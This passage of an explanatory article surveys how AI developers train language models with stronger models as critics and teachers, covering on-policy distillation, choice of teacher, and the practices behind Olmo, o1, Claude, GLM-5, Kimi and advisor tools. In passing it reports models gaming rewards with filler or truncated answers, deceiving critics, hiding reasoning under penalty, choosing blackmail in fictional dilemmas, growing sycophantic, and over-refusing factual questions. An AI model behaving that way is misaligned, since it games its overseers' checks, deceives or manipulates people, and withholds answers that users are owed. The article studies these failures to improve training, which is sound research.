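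A grade measures disagreement with the teacher, not correctness. Thinking Machines gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The actor treated it as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave low grades to the tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, because that answer followed naturally from what came before. In the cosine solution, a good teacher would give low grades to the false rule in the third step, but not to the 28 at the end.

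### Density, cost and access

On-policy distillation gives the actor much more information per answer than a critic's score does. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 10,000, while a teacher grades each token separately. The teacher can also grade an unfinished answer, so the actor doesn't have to finish every answer.

Thinking Machines cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team, which trained a small model on mathematics by imitation and then continued in two different ways.

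| Training | Score on AIME 2024 | GPU-hours for the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.0% | – |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Imitation, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

In its own experiment, the company took an 8-billion-parameter model that had reached 60% on the same test by imitating 400,000 answers. On-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts raised the score to 70%. The company estimates by extrapolation that reaching 70% through further imitation would have taken about 2 million prompts in total and 9 to 30 times as much computation as distillation. The higher figure includes the computation the teacher uses to write the answers.

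These savings depend on already having a suitable teacher. Thinking Machines also trained a model with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched the teacher in 7 to 10 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning had taken, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. It could do so because reinforcement learning had already found the successful strategies, and that search also took computation.

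Mathematics answers are also easy to check, so these comparisons don't show how a teacher would compare with a model critic on open-ended tasks. On-policy distillation doesn't always win, either. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO beat on-policy distillation from a 27-billion-parameter teacher on text, image and video tasks when training models of two sizes. A language model judged the free-form answers in these tests, and the ranking stayed the same with eight different judges.

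The method also requires the teacher's probability for each token the actor wrote, which many developers can't access, and the standard method assumes that both models divide text into the same tokens. A critic only has to return text. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) covers teachers that return only text, so the feedback has to come from comparing the actor's answers with the teacher's writing. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists several substitutes for the missing probabilities, including written feedback and rubrics, which largely return the stronger model to the role of a critic.

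### How an actor can exploit a teacher

An actor can make the reverse KL divergence small only by behaving as the teacher would, which is why Thinking Machines calls it "unhackable". But developers often train on the average grade per token, which an actor can raise by changing the length of its answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed two versions of this in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*.

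An actor can raise its average grade by adding filler. Suppose a faulty solution has 100 tokens with an average grade of −0.5. If the actor adds 900 filler tokens that the teacher predicts with certainty, each graded 0, the average rises to −0.05. An actor can also avoid the riskier steps by ending its answer after a standard opening that earns good grades, such as a restatement of the problem. In both cases the average grade kept rising while accuracy fell.

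Wang and colleagues prevented both problems in their experiments by limiting how much any single token's grade could count. They tried a hard cap and a logarithmic scale that shrinks extreme grades. The actor can cause these problems without fooling the teacher's judgement, so a more capable teacher would not by itself prevent either problem.

### Choosing a teacher

The strongest teacher can be the least effective. Wang and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-1.7B with four teachers. The student of the strongest, a 4-billion-parameter model with extra reinforcement learning, stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. The best results came from a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher with the same kind of extra training.

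To find out why, they measured whether a teacher's grades distinguish the actor's correct answers from its wrong ones:

$$\mathcal{I} = \text{average grade on correct answers} - \text{average grade on wrong answers}.$$

If a teacher's grades average −0.4 on correct answers and −0.3 on wrong ones, $\mathcal{I}$ is −0.1, and training discourages the correct answers more than the wrong ones. For the strongest teacher, $\mathcal{I}$ stayed negative throughout. That teacher probably solved problems so differently from the actor that its grades reflected style more than correctness. The best teacher's $\mathcal{I}$ also began below zero but later became positive, so someone who measured it early could have rejected that teacher.

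A teacher doesn't have to solve the training problems to help. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), Yang, Tang and colleagues gave two teachers one attempt at each problem, then assembled 7,000 problems that both had failed and 7,000 that both had solved. The table shows each actor's average gain in points across six mathematics tests.

| Actor | Teacher | Problems both teachers failed | Problems both teachers solved |
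|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | +6.1 | +4.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | +13.7 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | +1.2 | +0.2 |

For each actor, the smaller teacher was much better, and its success as a teacher hardly depended on whether it had solved the problems itself. The problems it failed were not necessarily beyond it, since a teacher that fails a problem once may solve it on another attempt. Both smaller teachers had undergone extra reinforcement learning. Yang, Tang and colleagues argue that these teachers passed on a way of reasoning, in particular a sense of where to keep several options open and where to commit to one. When the researchers gave an unsuccessful teacher a successful one's pattern of certainty and uncertainty, without changing which tokens the unsuccessful teacher preferred, the actor improved.

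The two studies seem to disagree about 4-billion-parameter teachers with extra reinforcement learning, since one failed and the other did very well. The difference may come from the actors. The teacher that failed was training a base model, while the one that succeeded was training a version of Qwen3-1.7B that had already learned to answer questions and probably wrote more like its teacher.

Even a well-matched teacher can favour a step from which it could finish the problem but the actor could not, as Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Follow the Teacher*. They therefore weight each token the teacher favours by how much it changes the actor's chance of success. If the actor succeeds 40% of the time from some point, but only 25% of the time after taking the teacher's next step, the weight is −0.15 and training discourages that step.

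Measuring this directly would require many new attempts from every step, so the method estimates it from the final results of ordinary answers. With Qwen3-1.7B as the actor, the method beat the alternatives, including GRPO and ordinary on-policy distillation, by 2.4 points on AIME 2024 and 3.3 on another competition. Its coding results were mixed. Besides a teacher, the method needs an answer key, a program or a critic to judge each finished answer.

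### Whose text should the actor learn from?

The case for on-policy distillation assumes that an actor learns more from text it wrote itself. Most comparisons with imitation change both who wrote the text and other parts of the training, such as how it measures the gap between actor and teacher. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied these separately. They taught a 1-billion-parameter Llama model medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, using 8-billion-parameter teachers.

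The best average accuracy was 72% with text from the actor and 73% with text from the teacher. The measure of disagreement mattered more than who wrote the text. Forward KL, which weights each possible token by the teacher's probability, gave 71% to 73% in every setting. Reverse KL, which uses the actor's probability instead, ranged from 35% to 72%. Its results depended heavily on the learning rate (how far each update moves the model) and were better with the actor's text.

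Using the actor's own text also did not protect its other abilities. Scores on unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower of two learning rates and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. The results differed only modestly between the two sources of text. The actor's text did help on harder versions of the arithmetic task, though this advantage often disappeared after further reinforcement learning. A developer who already has a collection of teacher answers can therefore often reuse it instead of generating new text throughout training.

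### When a critic is the better use

A critic is a poor way to teach an actor new facts, because a reward can only select among answers the actor already writes. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One critic was the far stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. On new questions, the models trained with this critic scored only 0.3 points out of 100 higher than untrained models that sampled 32 answers to each question and declined to answer where the samples disagreed most. Yue and Vance estimate that a knowledgeable critic corrects about one answer in a hundred.

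A critic's tendency to reject a whole category of answers passed to the actor much more easily. A smaller critic, set to accept only 35% of answers, rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. A Llama actor then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had previously been able to name. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

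On-policy distillation has a similar limit. The teacher can only grade tokens that the actor writes, so the actor has to learn new facts from text. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on internal company documents and ordinary chat. This raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher then brought IFEval back to 83% and raised the score on company questions to 41%.

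The stronger model is more useful as a critic than as a teacher when the developer can get only text from it and the actor needs feedback on its own attempts. The developer could still train the actor to imitate the stronger model's answers, but those answers wouldn't address the actor's particular mistakes.

A critic also has an advantage on tasks with many good answers. Suppose an actor starts a valid proof with a token that has probability 0.6 under the actor but 0.1 under the teacher, because the teacher gives more probability to another method. The token's grade is ln(0.1/0.6) ≈ −1.79, the same as a real mistake with those probabilities would receive. A critic can accept proofs by either method, and a rubric for a story can give full marks to very different plots.

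A critic also suits an actor that should surpass the stronger model, since a model may recognise a better answer than it would usually write. An actor that perfectly matches its teacher has the teacher's faults as well. However, a teacher is not a strict ceiling. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, train the actor to go further in the direction in which the teacher differs from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the actor's starting version. The ideal result is

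$$\log \pi = \log \pi_T + (\lambda - 1)\big(\log \pi_T - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

apart from a rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. With $\lambda = 1$, this is ordinary on-policy distillation. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the reference model gives the first a probability of 0.2 while the teacher gives it 0.4. With $\lambda = 1.25$, the actor's target is 0.46. In their experiments, this produced a single actor that outperformed several teachers in the teachers' own specialities. Each of those teachers was a copy of the actor with extra reinforcement learning in one field, so the result may not hold for a larger teacher with a different history.

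A developer may want a stronger model's help in recognising harmful or unclear answers without wanting the actor to adopt its writing style, even if the actor doesn't need to surpass it. The actor picks up less of that style from the stronger model's preference labels than from its text, and the developer can write the principles or rubric that the stronger model applies as a critic.

A critic and a teacher can also work together. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, the teacher had a critique in its prompt. According to *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026), such a teacher doesn't reason about the answer as it grades, so the critic can do the reasoning needed to find the mistake. A developer can improve the grades by using a larger critic, giving the critic more time to reason, or choosing a teacher that uses the feedback better.

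## How do AI developers use model critics in practice?

Developers mostly use model critics for conversation, writing and safety, where no program can check an answer. AI feedback has replaced human labels most fully in safety training and in the preference stage of open training recipes. For mathematics and code, developers prefer to compute rewards by comparing the final answer with a key or running the code against tests. People still write the rules and supply some of the example answers.

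Many of the critics are no stronger than the actor, as the table shows.

| Model in training | Critic | Is the critic stronger? | What guides the critic | Form of the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (Allen Institute for AI, 2024) | GPT-4o | Yes | Four aspects of quality | Scores, turned into preference labels |
| o1 (OpenAI, 2024) | A reward model | Not stated | Safety rules | Score |
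| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) | Kimi K2 | No | Rubrics | Comparison of pairs |
| Olmo 3 Think (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) | Qwen3-32B | For the 7B actor | A reference answer, if there is one | Score from 0 to 1 |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai, 2026) | Several unnamed models | Not stated | Not stated | Pass or fail, or a score |
| Claude (Anthropic, 2026) | Claude | Not in the published experiment | The constitution | Rankings and rewritten answers |

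### From GPT-4o's labels to checkable rewards

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, publishes its training data and code along with its models, so its work provides the most complete record of how developers use critics in training. Its *Tulu 3* recipe (2024) has three stages: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on AI preference labels, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

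*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes the second stage. Many models, some with 70 billion parameters, answered 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers. The developers turned the scores into preference pairs much as Zephyr's developers had, and trained an actor with 8 billion parameters on them. Using GPT-4o cost about $10,000, or 3.7 cents per prompt. Lee and colleagues estimated that a human comparison of two summaries costs 67 cents. At that price, one human label per prompt would have cost about $180,000.

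The third stage needs no critic, because the actor earns a reward only when its answer is correct. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the institute's next model, which kept this division. For the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, the developers also trained a reward model on the preference data. In the last stage, they used it only to initialize PPO's value function, so GPT-4o's preferences were not part of the reward.

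*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also proposes removing the critic from the second stage. One small model writes all the preferred answers, and an even smaller one writes all the rejected ones. Nobody has to judge the pairs because the better model usually writes the better answer, though some of the labels will be wrong.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used this method for their reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think. Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, because labelling with a critic works best with answers from a varied pool of models, and few open models show their reasoning. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter actor, training it to imitate the preferred answers lowered its average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while training it on the pairs with DPO raised the score from 70.3 to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the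 actor had already learned from better text than Qwen3-32B's, so those answers would help only in contrast with much worse ones.

The institute used both methods for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without reasoning first. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the data included 125,000 pairs labelled by which model wrote each response, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. The 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with the user's view, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone led to a lower rate than training on the author-labelled pairs alone, so doing without a critic may make a model more sycophantic.

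In the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 Think, a critic judges answers to conversational prompts, which make up about a fifth of the 105,000 prompts. Programs check the rest by comparing mathematical answers with a key, running code against tests and verifying that answers obey explicit instructions. The critic, Qwen3-32B, is much larger than the 7B actor but no larger than the 32B one. It judges with its reasoning mode turned off, while the actor reasons at length.

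The critic still seems useful. When the developers trained only on checkable instructions, the actor's score on the instruction-following test IFEval rose, but its score on the conversation test AlpacaEval fell. With the full mixture, both scores stayed high, which Ettinger and colleagues attribute to the critic. AlpacaEval also uses a language model as its judge, so part of this benefit may reflect preferences that the judge and the critic share.

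### Written rules for safety

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the safety training of its early reasoning models, including o1. OpenAI wanted the actor to know the written rules and reason about them. In Constitutional AI, the written principles guided the critic, but the actor never saw them when it learned from the labels.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but without any safety data. It puts the relevant safety rules in the model's prompt and has it answer, so that its reasoning refers to them. A reward model with access to the same rules filters the results. The reasoning model then learns to reproduce the remaining reasoning and answers without the rules in its prompt, so it has to recall the rules. The same reward model scores its new answers in the final stage, reinforcement learning.

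At that stage, the reward model scores only the answer, not the hidden reasoning. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, explains that penalising a model for bad thoughts can teach it to hide them and still act on them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends an encoded request for a payment method that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message in its reasoning, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. The reward model can score the refusal as correct without grading the reasoning behind it.

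People wrote the rules but didn't have to write or label any answers for this training. OpenAI found that o1 resisted harmful requests better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless ones. This comparison doesn't isolate the critic's contribution, because o1 reasons before answering and GPT-4o does not.

Anthropic has published less about the final training of its models. When it announced a new constitution in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the document to create training conversations, write suitable responses and rank possible responses. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes its own role in training as crucial. In the announcement, Anthropic doesn't specify which version of Claude ranks whose answers, how many rankings enter training, or how much human feedback remains. It also warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution.

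*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training meant to stop Claude from choosing harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. The researchers created conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical problem. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted each response, then reviewed the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better. After training on the rewritten responses, the trained model misbehaved in about 1% of the tests, compared with 19% without the rewriting step.

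The actor and the critic were both Claude Sonnet 4, so the gain didn't come from a stronger critic. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4, was available, but it was more prone to the misconduct the researchers wanted to remove. A stronger model can be a worse critic if it has the fault it is supposed to correct.

Using a critic only to filter answers was much less effective. Kutasov and colleagues also collected about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant itself faced a dilemma, and used a judge model to remove those in which the assistant chose the harmful action. Training on the rest lowered the actor's rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF training was even less effective, probably because that model was poor at judging such situations.

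The researchers then added instructions that led the assistant to explain its ethical reasoning. Training on the filtered responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The filtered conversations all showed acceptable behaviour in both cases, so most of the improvement came from better explanations, not from the judge's verdict.

### Mixed rewards in Chinese open-weight models

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes critics in several roles. Judge models or other evaluation systems mark each mathematics, science and code answer as pass or fail. Stronger models also helped to choose which mathematics and science problems the actor practised on, a role that doesn't involve grading its answers. The developers looked for problems that their previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that a model such as GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro could.

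For open-ended tasks, GLM-5's developers combine fixed rules, learned reward models and generative reward models, which are language models that write an evaluation. They consider the generative models harder to exploit than the learned ones, but less consistent in their scores.

This only partly matches the research. Liu and colleagues found that a critic that reasons can delay exploitation or change its form, but their actors still learned to deceive such critics. GLM-5's developers don't report how much each reward contributes, so we can't tell how well the mixture solves the problem.

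They also added answers written by human experts. They observed that training only on model-written text tends to produce verbose and formulaic answers. The human examples give the actor a different style to learn from.

The last stage of GLM-5's training uses on-policy distillation to restore skills the model lost as it moved between kinds of training. The teachers are earlier versions of GLM-5, each from the end of a different stage. The model generates one answer per prompt, compared with 32 during reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, because the teacher's grades remove the need to compare a group of answers.

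Moonshot combines checkable rewards with self-criticism in *Kimi K2* (2025). The model first learns to judge answers from existing preference data. It then compares pairs of its own answers to general prompts, using rubrics, some of them written by people. During reinforcement learning, the developers keep training the critic on tasks with checkable answers. This regularly corrects its judgement against an outside standard, although being right about mathematics doesn't guarantee that it judges essays well.

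DeepSeek trains separate specialist models for DeepSeek-V4 with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then uses them as teachers to combine their skills in one model through on-policy distillation. Kili Technology, which sells data-labelling services, reports that there are more than ten teachers. Kili also says that DeepSeek uses a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to check. This reduces the need for human annotation but still requires data with rubrics. The model being trained serves as its own reward model, and training improves its answers and judgements together.

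Some specialised models use no critic during reinforcement learning. *MusaCoder* (2026) describes a model that writes kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors. Its reward depends on whether the code compiles, gives correct results and runs fast. Speed counts only if the code is correct and doesn't call an existing library to do the work. Without that rule, the model could earn rewards for kernels it hadn't written, so developers need to protect program checks against exploitation too.

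### Advice while the actor works

A stronger model can also advise a cheaper one during a task, as in the research on trained advisors, without changing either model's weights. Anthropic sells this as a feature for developers, described in *The advisor strategy* (2026). A cheaper Claude model, Sonnet or Haiku, carries out the task and decides when to consult the more capable Opus.

According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation, the advisor receives the full record of the task so far, including the developer's instructions and any tool results, but can't use tools itself. It replies with a plan or a correction, usually 400 to 700 tokens long. The actor sees this advice but not the reasoning behind it.

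The largest published gain is on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus 4.6 as its advisor. The pair scored 29% lower than Sonnet but cost 85% less per task. The results don't include Haiku advised by another copy of itself, so they don't separate the effect of a stronger advisor from the effect of stopping to plan.

The advisor raised Sonnet 4.6's score on a multilingual programming test by 2.7 percentage points and cut the cost per task by 11.9%. This comparison is less clear because Sonnet could think before answering when it worked alone, but with the advisor its thinking was off and it had extra instructions from Anthropic. Some of the saving may have come from turning off thinking.

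Anthropic requires the advisor to be at least as capable as the actor. The advisor helps less as the gap in ability narrows, and it helps little on simple questions that need no plan. The timing of the actor's request also matters. Anthropic found that reminding Haiku 4.5 to consult its advisor, if it hadn't done so in its first turn, raised its success rate by about 7 points. The same reminder had no measurable effect on Sonnet's success rate and slightly lowered Opus's.

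A reminder can also come too early. On tasks where the actor normally waited until at least its seventh turn to consult the advisor, a reminder before the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. The advisor had little information that early, and the consultation could replace a better-timed one.

### What developers disclose and permit

Published accounts often leave out the details needed to evaluate a critic. The GLM-5 report describes these training stages without naming the judge models or giving their error rates. NVIDIA, which hosts DeepSeek-V4-Pro, lists the collection and labelling of the model's training data as "Undisclosed".

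Even a published reward formula may not be enough to repeat the training. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 can divide a task among several agents, and the model that coordinates them receives the reward

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}.$$

The three terms reward success at the task, real speedups from parallel work, and agents that finish their work. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ fall to zero during training so the model can't keep earning rewards by starting unnecessary agents. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot hasn't released enough detail about the data, the optimisation method or the effect of each component for others to reproduce the result.

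Contracts also limit which models a developer can use as critics. As of 2025, OpenAI's terms of use prohibited customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's commercial terms prohibited using its services to train them. These terms can apply to critics as well as teachers, because a critic's scores and critiques are also output. Technical measures can have a similar effect. When the newest Opus model acts as an advisor, Anthropic encrypts its advice, so customers cannot check it or collect it as training data. Customers can still read advice from the older Opus 4.8.

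Some open-weight models don't have these restrictions. DeepSeek releases the weights of DeepSeek-V4 under the MIT License, which allows almost any use, including training other models. Separate terms cover access through DeepSeek's own service, so a developer has more freedom when running the critic on their own hardware.
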